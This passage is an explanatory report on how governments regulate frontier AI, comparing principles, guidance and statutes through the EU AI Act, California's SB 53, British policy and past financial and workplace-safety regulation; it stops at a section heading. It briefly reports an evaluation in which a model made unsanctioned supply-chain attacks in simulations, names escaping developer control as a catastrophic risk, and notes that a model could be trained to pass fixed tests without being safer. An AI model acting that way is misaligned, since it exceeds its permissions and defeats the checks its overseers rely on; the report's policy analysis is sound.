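# Principles, guidance or statute: how governments regulate frontier AI and when they decide to legislate

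## What principles, guidance and statutes are, and how each binds an AI developer

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer, so it can help a pharmacist but also someone planning to poison people. Since 2023, some governments have published broad principles or advice for the companies that build these models, some have passed laws, and many have delayed choosing between the two.

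Frontier AI is awkward to define in law because the frontier keeps moving. Legislators who need a fixed threshold mostly base it on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The European Union presumes that any model above 10²⁵ belongs in its strictest class, general-purpose models "with systemic risk".

Few companies cross either threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026, found that only a handful of firms have the computing power, expertise and money to keep advancing frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part in the debates over nearly all the laws and codes in the comparison. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI, which estimates how much computation goes into notable models, counted three models above 10²⁶ operations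 and around fifteen more above 10²⁵. A government can therefore know every frontier developer by name, and informal promises are more realistic than they would be in an industry of thousands of firms.

Legislators are mainly concerned with large harms. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) concerns "catastrophic risk," meaning the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the model must do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. European law also covers large-scale manipulation and harms to fundamental rights.

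Nobody can tell from a model's design everything it will be able to do. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that dangerous abilities can emerge during training without anyone intending them, so developers and governments test the model itself. Model evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or for weaknesses in its safeguards. An evaluator might put the model in a simulated company network to see whether it can break in, or ask specialists to try to get it to do things it would normally refuse, a practice known as red-teaming. The results depend heavily on the tester's effort, because a model that fails a task when simply asked may succeed with software tools, better prompts or extra training. Schuett and colleagues think the companies do this best, since they know which techniques work on their own models. This leaves governments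 writing requirements for a kind of test that the companies understand better than they do.

An AI safety institute is a public body that evaluates frontier models and researches their risks, usually without power to compel developers. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), is part of the Cabinet Office, according to its government page. It tests models for cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous action, safeguards and effects on society. AISI reports that it has worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to test their most advanced models. In September 2026 it published an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in simulations, made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI can publish such a finding but cannot forbid a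 release, because it is not a regulator and the decision stays with the developer, as the trade body techUK (2024) explained. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests models before release under voluntary agreements with five companies.

### Precision and legal force

Arguments over whether to "regulate AI" often merge two questions: how precise a requirement is, and what legal force it has.

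A principle is a broadly worded requirement that states an aim, such as "keep risks acceptably low", and leaves the means open. A rule is a specific requirement that sets out in advance what someone must do, such as reporting an incident within a set number of days. Schuett and colleagues use the standard illustration from road law, in which a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. A camera can check whether a driver broke the limit, but deciding whether a speed was reasonable requires judgment about the weather, the traffic and the driver. Most requirements fall somewhere between the two, and the labels are relative. The same chapter gives a duty to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before release as an example of a rule. That duty is a rule compared with "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", but it looks more like a principle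 compared with a long test protocol with pass marks.

Legal force also varies. A voluntary commitment is a developer's public promise that no regulator can enforce as such. Guidance is official, non-binding advice on how to behave or comply. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it can contain principles, rules or both. An instrument with more legal force is not necessarily more precise, and there are real examples of every combination of the two.

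| | Principle | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment or code | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024): companies promise a policy for keeping severe risks acceptable, and choose the thresholds themselves | EU Code of Practice (2025): signatories report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days |
| Guidance | AI Risk Management Framework (2023) of NIST, the US standards agency: organisations should identify, measure and manage AI risks by means that suit them | EU AI Office guidelines (2025): a model that generates language counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations |
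| Statute | EU AI Act (2024): providers of the most capable models ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity | California SB 53 (2025): frontier developers report a critical safety incident within 15 days |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but it sets out general principles rather than detailed rules. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with "protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to the copy of *Article 55* hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, but the article doesn't list those protocols. CSIS counts four such duties, on evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, and finds that they don't detail how to comply.

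The detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which no company has to sign. A signatory must settle its safety framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market, and must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must report a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on severity. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

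A code of practice of this kind is a detailed document, often written with industry, that shows one accepted way to meet a broader duty. It fits the top row of the table only loosely, because although signing is voluntary, a developer that doesn't sign must still satisfy the AI Office that it meets the duty by other adequate means.

### How a law gets made and filled in

Law on a technical subject usually comes in layers. At the top is primary legislation, the statute itself: an Act of Parliament in Britain, an Act of Congress in the United States. The statute may give a minister or an agency the power to make regulations, which bind as the statute does but need less parliamentary time. The British call these secondary legislation, and the nearest EU equivalents are delegated and implementing acts. Below them comes the regulator's guidance, which explains how the regulator reads the law and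 what it expects to see. (The EU's vocabulary causes trouble here. The AI Act is formally a "Regulation", but the European Parliament and the Council passed it, so in the sense used here it is a statute.)

The EU sets one of its thresholds in statute and another in guidance. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can amend that figure by delegated act as the technology develops, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. The lower figure of 10²³, which identifies general-purpose models, comes from AI Office guidance, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, and the office can revise it without legislative approval.

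A framework statute sets aims and powers and leaves most detail to later regulations or guidance. When one passes, developers may still have little idea what they will have to do.

### One requirement, written six ways

Suppose a government wants developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. The wordings below are illustrative, though the broad statutory one is close to the most abstract version Schuett and colleagues propose.

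| | As a principle | As a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | "We will assess our models for severe risks before we release them." | "Before each release we will run our published biology and cyber tests and give the national institute 30 days' access." |
| Guidance | "Developers should test models by methods that suit their capabilities." | "Developers should run these five tests, with these tools enabled, and record the results on this form." |
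| Statute | "A developer must use adequate methods to test a frontier model before release." | "A developer must not release a frontier model until an independent evaluator has run the tests in the Schedule and filed the results." |

A company that makes a voluntary commitment checks its own compliance. A safety institute may also check if the company gives it access, and outsiders may do so using published documents. CSIS reports that one such outside effort, the Seoul Commitment Tracker, gave Anthropic a B– for keeping its Seoul promises and every other leading developer a C or worse. The companies faced no penalty beyond the poor grades. A company can also rewrite its promise whenever its managers agree to. Precise wording still matters because it makes a broken promise easier to prove. A missed 30-day access period is obvious, while hardly anyone could prove that a company did not "assess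 severe risks".

Departing from guidance is not in itself an offence, and no inspector is assigned to check compliance with it. But a regulator may judge a developer against guidance when enforcing some other duty, and a developer that ignored it may then have to explain why. The body that issued the guidance can change it without a vote in the legislature, though the change may still be slow. Schuett and colleagues observe that voluntary standards can take a long time to update when many parties have to reach consensus.

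The EU's code is an example of a detailed text backed by a binding duty. Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment, including model evaluations, before they place a model on the market. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already accepted as safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The AI Office checks whether they comply. A signatory that skips the tests loses its easiest way to prove that it has met Article 55, the binding duty that carries penalties. But the drafters wrote that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a company could in theory do everything in it and still face questions.

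If a developer breaches the statute itself, a public authority can act against it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model and order its recall, powers listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026). If the duty is a principle, the two sides will argue about whether the testing was good enough, and both will need experts, whereas if it is a rule, as in the bottom-right cell of the table, the authority mainly has to establish whether the tests took place. Few legislatures have put such a rule in statute. Illinois's S.B. 315, which state lawmakers approved in 2026, makes outside evaluation compulsory, while the California and New York statutes leave it optional.

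California's SB 53 takes a different approach by letting developers choose their own tests. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write a framework describing how they look for catastrophic risks, publish it and comply with it. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments. If a company breaks its own framework, only the state's Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The statute therefore makes something very like a voluntary commitment enforceable. A developer can still revise its framework, even to weaken its tests, as long as the new version covers the topics the statute lists and the developer publishes it with its reasons within 30 days.

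Statutes are usually the slowest of these texts to change. SB 53 was quick by legislative standards, but it still took almost nine months from its introduction on 7 January 2025 to the governor's signature on 29 September, not counting the time spent on an earlier, tougher bill by the same senator, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

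### Provisions that control timing

Because amendment is slow, drafters often build dates and conditions into the law itself.

A review clause obliges a government to examine a law or policy by a set date or at set intervals, but not to change it. Under *Article 112* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, and must review the list of prohibited practices every year. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The Legislature does not have to act on the recommendation.

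A trigger is an event or measured level, such as a serious incident, that starts a review or a duty. The 10²⁵ threshold triggers duties, while a serious incident or near miss can trigger a review under the EU code. A signatory must reassess its safety framework when such an event suggests that its models' risks are no longer acceptable, and in any case every 12 months, so a review is still due if nobody notices the event.

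Under a sunset clause, a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The AI Act as a whole has no sunset clause, but it sets a time limit on one power, the Commission's authority to amend parts of the Act by delegated act.

Delayed commencement means passing a law now and bringing its duties into force later. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its prohibitions did not apply until February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models until August 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2024). The Commission's power to enforce those duties began in August 2026. Legislators can also postpone a start date. Most of the Act's remaining provisions, including many on "high-risk" AI systems, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that postponed the high-risk duties entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline (Future of Life Institute, *Digital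 Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

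## The arguments for broad principles and for detailed rules

Lawyers were debating whether laws should be broad or precise long before AI. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American law professor Louis Kaplow recast the debate as a question of cost. "Standard" is the usual American legal term for a principle. Lawmakers who write a standard put off most of the work of deciding what people must do. People have to work out what the standard requires before they act, and a court or regulator has to work it out again when judging what they did. Rules therefore tend to cost more to create than standards, but less each time someone applies them.

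How hard it is to find out what a law means also affects whether people follow it. A company is more likely to comply if it can look up its duty in a minute than if it needs a team of lawyers and engineers to interpret it.

Kaplow treated a law's complexity as a separate question. The common complaint that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct is often about simple rules. A single speed limit, for example, may be too low for an empty road and too high for thick fog. Separate limits for each condition would fit better but take more work to write.

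### A worked example

Suppose, using illustrative numbers in arbitrary units, that a rule on testing models before release costs 20 to write and 1 each time it applies, while a principle costs 5 to write and 4 each time. Each model release counts as one application, for which the developer works out its duty and the regulator checks. After *n* applications, the rule has cost 20 + *n* and the principle 5 + 4*n*, so the totals are equal at five applications. The principle is cheaper for fewer than five applications, and the rule is cheaper for more.

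Now suppose there are three frontier developers and each releases one model a year.

| Illustrative case | Applications | Cost of rule | Cost of principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is out of date after one year | 3 | 23 | 17 |
| Break-even | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| The rule lasts four years | 12 | 32 | 53 |
| Over four years, lawmakers rewrite the rule every year | 12 | 92 | 53 |

Drafting a speed limit costs almost nothing per journey because the limit governs millions of drivers for decades, whereas a testing rule for frontier models governs a handful of companies and may be obsolete before it has applied five times. If the testing rule lasts four years, though, the principle costs well over 1.5 times as much as the rule. The case for principles in this example therefore depends more on how fast rules go out of date than on how few developers there are.

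The comparison also depends on what counts as an application. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers now update their models almost weekly. If the testing duty applied to every update, three developers would produce about 150 applications a year, and the rule would cost 170 while the principle would cost 605. The real gap would be smaller, since a developer that has settled a point with its regulator one week needn't argue it again the next. Even so, the more often a duty arises, the stronger the case for a rule.

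The calculation doesn't account for lawmakers getting the rule wrong. When they do, developers pay to run a test that misses the danger it was meant to detect.

### The case for starting with principles

That possibility is central to the chapter by Schuett and colleagues, which makes the fullest argument for principles in frontier AI. They argue that rules give companies more certainty, treat them all alike, and let regulators check compliance cheaply. But rule-makers have to know what good conduct is before they can prescribe it, and a company that must use a prescribed safety measure has little reason to invent a better one. Lawmakers can adopt a principle while the right conduct is still unknown and leave companies, which usually know more, to work it out. However, principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce. A regulator with wide discretion may use it arbitrarily,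 and some companies will do too little because they are comfortable with risk.

The chapter recommends choosing between a principle and a rule separately for each requirement. Lawmakers should consider how well anyone understands the risk, whether it is clear what conduct would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the companies' interests match the public's. The duty to report information can be a rule because governments can already list the kinds of information a developer must report. Screening training data for dangerous material should stay a principle for now, because nobody yet knows the full range of risks a dataset can pose.

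For frontier AI as a whole, the argument rests on seven premises. The first two are that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many safety practices are still new. The chapter, published in 2024, described testing models for dangerous capabilities as far from a rigorous science. This is a good reason not to write a particular test into a statute, but a weaker reason to leave every requirement broad, since lawmakers can set a deadline for reporting incidents without a rigorous way to test models, as California has done.

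A third premise is that developers are best placed to invent safety measures. They employ many of the leading researchers and can give them unrestricted access to the models. The chapter's example of a specific rule requires developers to fine-tune their models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model using people's ratings of answers. According to the chapter, OpenAI developed that technique. A law requiring it by name would have obliged every developer to use one company's method and given them little incentive to find a better one.

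The premise about incentives is the most awkward for the argument. Schuett and colleagues assume that market pressure will lead developers to spend too little on safety, which means that the companies they would rely on to interpret a principle have a financial interest in interpreting it loosely. They admit that the premise could favour either form. Rules look better if companies can't be trusted to interpret a principle honestly, but principles look better if companies would look for loopholes in any rule. They use the premise to argue for close supervision, whichever form the law takes.

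Two more premises are that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for it. The last is that frontier developers can tolerate legal uncertainty because they are few and worth billions.

The chapter therefore recommends that legislators first require developers to follow high-level principles, such as keeping risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties should then closely monitor how the companies comply. That would require powers to investigate, duties to share information, and perhaps a requirement to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The chapter also suggests stationing some regulators permanently in developers' offices. Governments should meanwhile build up their own expertise urgently, and turn principles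 into rules as good practice becomes clear.

According to the chapter, anyone who rejects a premise may reasonably prefer more rules from the start. Those could specify permitted training procedures, ban listed capabilities or cap the computation used to train a model. American nuclear regulation went the other way, from rules towards principles. Regulators began with detailed requirements but loosened them from the 1990s, after finding them burdensome and yet unable to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island. An important difference, the chapter notes, is that the US military developed nuclear technology first, so the regulators initially knew more than the industry did.

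### Whether regulators can judge what they cannot write

Checking a safety case is plausibly easier than drafting one, because an inspector can find a flaw without knowing how to write a better case. But the inspector can only examine the evidence provided, and the developer chose most of it.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) contrasts AI with other industries. A car regulator, for example, can buy a car, take it apart and apply public knowledge of physics and engineering. Academic and government researchers can't reproduce the largest AI models or the way companies train them, and the people who might answer the most important questions work under confidentiality agreements, so governments mostly know what the companies have chosen to tell them.

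The AI safety institutes have reduced this gap, and Britain's has shown that a public body can do demanding technical work. But companies give it access voluntarily, and testing a model is a narrower task than judging whether a company's whole approach to risk is adequate. The EU's AI Office can compel access, but by December 2026 it had held that power for only four months. Some governments therefore have the expertise that Schuett and colleagues want, but few have combined it with legal authority, and none has long experience of using both on frontier AI.

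British financial regulation shows what can go wrong even when a regulator has both.

### Financial regulation in Britain before and after 2008

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's main financial regulator until 2013, began its rulebook with eleven broad principles, one of which required firms to treat customers fairly. Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, traced what happened to this approach in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010). The FSA never relied on principles alone, and its rulebook also contained several thousand pages of more detailed rules.

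In 2007 the FSA set out its reasons for relying more heavily on principles. It argued that detailed rules had failed to stop firms from mis-selling financial products. Principles would last longer in a changing market, and senior managers and small firms could read them. The FSA also expected firms facing fewer detailed provisions to pay more attention to the purpose of the law than to its wording. John Tiner, then its chief executive, called replacing many rules with principles "the natural next step", as Compliance Week reported. The policy also had a commercial use, because London was competing with New York for financial business.

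Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, ran short of funding in September 2007, and its depositors queued to withdraw their savings. The FSA was supposed to keep the bank under "close and continuous" monitoring. Black writes that in practice the monitoring was remote and occasional, while the FSA as a whole believed it was doing much more.

Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, explained the thinking behind this to Parliament. Supervisors had checked that a bank had proper systems and reporting lines, left managers to decide whether the business made sense, and trusted markets to correct mistakes. Risk.net's *FSA chair blames government for light-touch regulation* reports that Turner also said politicians had pressed the FSA to be less intrusive, and conceded that the light touch had been a mistake.

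Hector Sants, Tiner's successor, announced the change of style in March 2009. Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009), a law firm's summary of the speech, quotes him as saying that the approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Sants called operating on principles alone "illusory". Supervisors would now judge senior managers' decisions and step in if they expected those decisions to cause harm. The FSA was hiring 280 more specialists and supervisors, an increase of 30%. Between October 2008 and January 2010, it interviewed 332 candidates for influential positions in financial firms and rejected 25. Its fines rose by 53% in 2009–10.

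The FSA did not conclude that principles had failed and that it should have used rules instead. Sants said that it had adapted the approach and had "not jettisoned it", as Risk.net reported in *People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants*. Most of the rulebook stayed the same, but supervisors changed how closely they examined firms and how far they believed them.

Black also found that the FSA had been using principles quite aggressively in the retail market before the crisis. It had built a programme on the single principle that firms must treat retail customers fairly. Firms had to show that they achieved six outcomes, from the design of a product to the service after its sale, and to send in "mystery shoppers" to test their own sales staff. The share of enforcement cases based only on principles rose from 30% to 44% in the year to 2007–08. Black attributes the gentler treatment of large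 banks to politics, since retail customers vote and their business stays in the country, whereas wholesale banking could move abroad. The trouble may have been that the regulator was, in Black's phrase, "not principles based enough".

Detailed rules also performed badly in the crisis, so it was not a clean test of principles against rules. *The Turner Review* (2009), the FSA's own reassessment, lists growing leverage, shadow banking and misplaced reliance on sophisticated mathematics among the causes, and those problems were international. The political part of the story still applies rather well to AI. Like the wholesale banks, frontier developers are few and can move work between countries, and governments compete for their investment.

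### Health and safety at work since 1974

A more encouraging British precedent is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Parliament passed it after a committee under Lord Robens complained that the existing law was too detailed, fragmented and hard to keep up to date. The Act places a general duty on every employer to ensure the health and safety of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under the courts' strict reading of those words, an employer can stop adding precautions only when the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

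Employers who want to know what this means for a particular hazard can consult approved codes of practice, for which the Health and Safety Executive is now responsible. Breaking a code is not an offence. But if prosecutors show that an employer ignored a relevant part of one, the court will treat the breach of duty as proved unless the employer shows that it complied another way. The Act also makes the employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more. An employer can therefore depart from the code when it has a better method, but it bears the risk of being wrong. Inspectors can also order a dangerous activity to stop without waiting for a prosecution.

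The arrangement also allows detailed rules. For example, regulations under the Act set a numerical limit for asbestos fibres in the air, because the danger is well understood and a laboratory can measure the fibres.

Britain has also used safety cases to regulate offshore oil. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, the government moved offshore safety from the energy department, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. It then required operators to submit a safety case, which the regulator had to accept before an installation could operate. Schuett and colleagues suggest a similar approach for frontier models.

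In 1974 about 650 employees died in accidents at work in Britain. In the early 2020s fewer than 150 workers a year did, even counting the self-employed. The Act doesn't account for the whole fall, because many people had moved from mines and factories into offices.

A general duty filled in by codes is an attractive model for AI. The EU's code of practice already supplements the AI Act in a similar way, and Britain is debating a general duty to prevent harm as part of its dispute over a frontier AI law. But "reasonably practicable" has a fairly definite meaning in a factory because inspectors have seen thousands of factories and learned from small accidents which precautions work. Frontier AI has only a few developers and little accepted practice, and nobody would want to learn how to prevent the gravest risks through repeated accidents.

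### Uncertainty, enforcement, capture and box-ticking

Companies object to principles mainly because they can't tell whether they are complying. Black uses the term "interpretive risk" for the chance that a firm reads a principle one way and the regulator or a court later reads it another. A regulator can reduce that chance by publishing guidance, or reduce the harm by treating honest mistakes leniently. The FSA tried the first approach by "confirming" guidance that industry had written. Firms could rely on that guidance as a defence against enforcement, and the FSA promised not to punish them merely for departing from it. Black warns that if a regulator punishes every small misreading, firms will demand detailed rules and the principles will not last.

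Schuett and colleagues reply that frontier developers are rich enough to bear the uncertainty. That is true of today's frontier companies, but as Ball points out, a fixed computing threshold will catch smaller ones as training gets cheaper. Lawmakers who rely on this reply need to keep raising the threshold or limit the duty to large firms, as California does with some of its requirements.

Another worry is that regulators won't enforce a vague duty because companies will have better experts than they do. One answer is to shift the burden of proof, as the 1974 Act does. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021), a theoretical analysis, offers another. If a state ignores clear breaches of a rule, everyone can see that it is unable or unwilling to enforce it, and companies can start to break the law with some confidence. If it ignores a doubtful breach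 of a standard, companies can't be sure whether the regulator is weak or thought the conduct acceptable, so some may go on complying. This argument applies to AI only to a limited extent, because it depends on companies being unsure of the state's capacity, and a few large developers that deal with the same small agency every week will soon learn what it can do.

Capture is the danger that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Principles seem to increase that danger, because the regulator and the companies work out what the principles mean in long private conversations, and in AI the regulator also depends on the companies for information. Rules don't reliably prevent capture either, because if only the industry understands the subject, it will have a large say in drafting them. The FSA's record also suggests that capture doesn't depend only on the choice between principles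 and rules, since under the same principles the FSA was tough on retail firms and lenient with wholesale banks. Schuett and colleagues propose bringing in independent evaluators and building expertise inside government. Independent evaluators would help against private persuasion, but would do little about the kind of pressure from elected politicians that Turner described.

The standard objection to rules is that companies satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose, or exploit the gap between the two. Black gives the example of British hospitals that learned to "hit the target and miss the point". Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution while the test was running. A developer facing a fixed list of test questions could likewise train a model to pass them without making it any safer.

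Defenders of rules can answer that principles decay in the same way once regulators interpret them rigidly, and that firms learn to produce the right paperwork for principles too. Black (2008) argued in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, written before the worst of the crisis, that detailed rules do not necessarily avoid the weaknesses of principles. Rules and principles both depend on some trust between regulator and firm. Rules also have a practical advantage with badly informed or badly intentioned companies, because an inspector can point to the text and tell them to do what it says.

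The objections to principles and to rules are a reason to use both. As Black notes, a regulator with only rules can do little about a company that games their wording, because the company has broken no rule. Rules are still useful because a deadline or a reporting form could settle matters that the regulator would otherwise have to argue about under a principle.

### Private rule-makers under a statute

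These arguments assume that a government body will write the rules or judge compliance with the principles. Some researchers doubt that any government can do either fast enough, and want a statute that lets private bodies take on much of both tasks. The FSA tried something like this on a small scale when it cut its own rules on money laundering to two pages and relied on detailed guidance from an industry group.

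Hadfield wants governments to create regulatory markets, in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private firms to act as regulators. AI developers must buy regulation from one of these firms, which compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving the outcomes. The government supervises the firms and can withdraw their licences. The statute would mainly set up institutions and procedures, and would contain few rules on how a model must behave.

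Hadfield would begin with something simpler, a national register of frontier models, which Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2023. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computation and data they used, how they had tested the model, and what they knew of its abilities and dangers. They wouldn't have to pass any test. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as employers check that someone has the right to work. Buyers would then do most of the policing, and the government could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration. The staff running the register would also gain the expertise a later regulator would need.

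Ball would make the private system optional. Government would authorise several private bodies, and a developer could submit to one of them. The body would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort liability, meaning civil claims for damages, when customers misuse its models. The protection would not extend to other kinds of law, such as civil rights or consumer protection. Ball would have these bodies oversee the whole company, including its internal models and security practices, because individual models change too often to be a stable target for regulation.

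Developers would be more likely to join the more they fear being sued. If courts rarely hold a developer responsible for what its users do, the protection is worth little, and the companies with the weakest safety practices can stay out. Hadfield's version avoids that problem by requiring developers to take part, but it demands more of the legislature that has to pass it.

When private regulators compete, a developer may choose the least demanding one. Before 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could switch to another agency, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but any such safeguard depends on the government being able to tell a lax regulator from an efficient one and being willing to shut the lax one down, even if every large developer in the country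 uses it.

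## The United Kingdom, 2023 to summer 2026: principles for regulators and a bill that did not come

Licensing private regulators, as Hadfield proposes, would require a statute, which the British government's first plan for AI deliberately avoided. Donelan (2023), then technology secretary in Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, launched the plan in the House of Commons on 29 March 2023 with *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*.

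A white paper is a document in which a British government sets out its policy, often before it introduces a bill. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) contained five principles for developing and using AI in every part of the economy:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work reliably and securely, and the people responsible for them should keep identifying and managing the risks.
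- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that suits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Fairness.** AI systems should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair results in a market.
- **Accountability and governance.** It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to use.
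- **Contestability and redress.** People should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

These principles were only guidance, and the government addressed them first to regulators. Each existing regulator would work out what they meant in its own field, apply them under the laws it already enforced, and publish advice for companies. That advice was due in six to twelve months, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2023). The government would legislate only after the first twelve months, and only if necessary. Meanwhile, a team inside government would monitor the results and look for risks that no regulator covered. Ministers rejected a single AI regulator because they expected it to conflict with existing expert bodies.

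The government expected to give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to the principles after the initial period, "when parliamentary time allows". A regulator under such a duty must take the principles into account, but may still decide that something else matters more. The duty would have applied only to regulators, so AI developers would have had no new obligations. Ministers said they would drop it if monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles well without it. Parliament had not enacted the duty when the Conservatives lost office in July 2024.

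### One insurance price and four regulators

The UK government illustrated the existing law with a fictional insurer that uses AI to set its premiums. Data protection, equality, consumer protection and financial services law might all apply to it.

Suppose the insurer builds its pricing tool on a frontier developer's general-purpose model, and the tool charges more in neighbourhoods where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. At least four regulators might take an interest, and broadly they could ask about the following.

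| Regulator | At the insurer | At the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office | Whether it uses applicants' personal data fairly, including in automated decisions | Whether it used personal data lawfully in training |
| Financial Conduct Authority | Whether its pricing meets the rules for financial firms | Usually nothing, because the developer sells no insurance |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Whether its prices discriminate unlawfully by race | Usually nothing, because the developer does not set the prices |
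| Competition and Markets Authority | Whether it misleads its customers | Whether it misleads its own customers or abuses a strong market position |

Compliance is laborious for the insurer, because four regulators may interpret fairness differently and the white paper acknowledged that companies had little help in finding out which rules applied to them. Even so, a regulator can make the insurer change its price.

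The problem is harder to fix at its source if the source is the underlying model. The insurer can stop using the tool or adjust its output, but it can't change the developer's training data. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, makes the same point about dangerous abilities. Only the developer can alter the training data or teach the model to refuse a harmful request, and it usually knows far more than its customers about what the model can do.

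If someone asks the same model for help making a nerve agent, the police can pursue that person. The developer must still obey data protection and competition law. But none of the four regulators is responsible for checking whether the developer tested for this ability before release, or for deciding whether the results were good enough, which are the questions that matter most for frontier AI.

The government acknowledged that some AI risks arise across regulators' remits or in the gaps between them, and it expected its monitoring team to find them. Ministers thought it premature to regulate the kind of model behind ChatGPT, which had come out only four months earlier. In remarks that Ritchie and colleagues quote, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired a House of Lords committee on AI, called the plan "toothless exhortation" and said that it failed to regulate AI development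 at all where no regulator existed.

### The case for using existing regulators

Ministers could publish and revise principles without waiting for Parliament. They also did not have to write a legal definition of AI. The UK government instead described AI by two characteristics: adaptivity, meaning that a system learns patterns its programmers did not specify, and autonomy, meaning that it can make decisions without continuing human control. Regulators could adapt this description to their own fields, whereas a statutory definition might soon be out of date.

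The government announced the plan quickly but was slower to carry it out. In February 2024 it published new guidance to help regulators apply the principles, and asked a number of them to set out their approach to AI by 30 April, thirteen months after the white paper. California later passed SB 53 in less time than that, though on its second attempt.

The argument from sector knowledge is stronger. An AI system that looks for scratches on machinery in a power station poses little danger, even though the power station is critical infrastructure. A chatbot that handles complaints for a clothes shop needs less supervision than a similar one that helps diagnose patients. A regulator that knows the industry can tell these cases apart and also consider what people lose if a hospital or a factory doesn't use AI. The medicines regulator had already published a plan in 2022 for regulating software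 and AI in medical devices.

The white paper admitted, though, that some regulators had little AI expertise. In February 2024 the government put £10 million, shared among the regulators, into improving it. Sector knowledge also doesn't help with general-purpose models, which belong to no single sector. A medicines inspector knows what a safe diagnostic tool looks like, but nobody had decades of experience with general-purpose models that might help someone attack a computer network.

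The government's third argument was growth. Almost 90% of businesses in the British AI sector were small or very small, and the government feared that complicated rules would take up money and time they needed to build products. It also hoped to attract foreign companies by being less demanding than the EU. These are fair reasons not to impose heavy duties on everyone who uses AI, but they hardly count against a duty that applies only to the few companies at the frontier. Ritchie and colleagues add that most of the economic gain from AI will probably come from people using it, and comparatively little from developing the most advanced models in Britain.

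### What the 2024 response required before legislation

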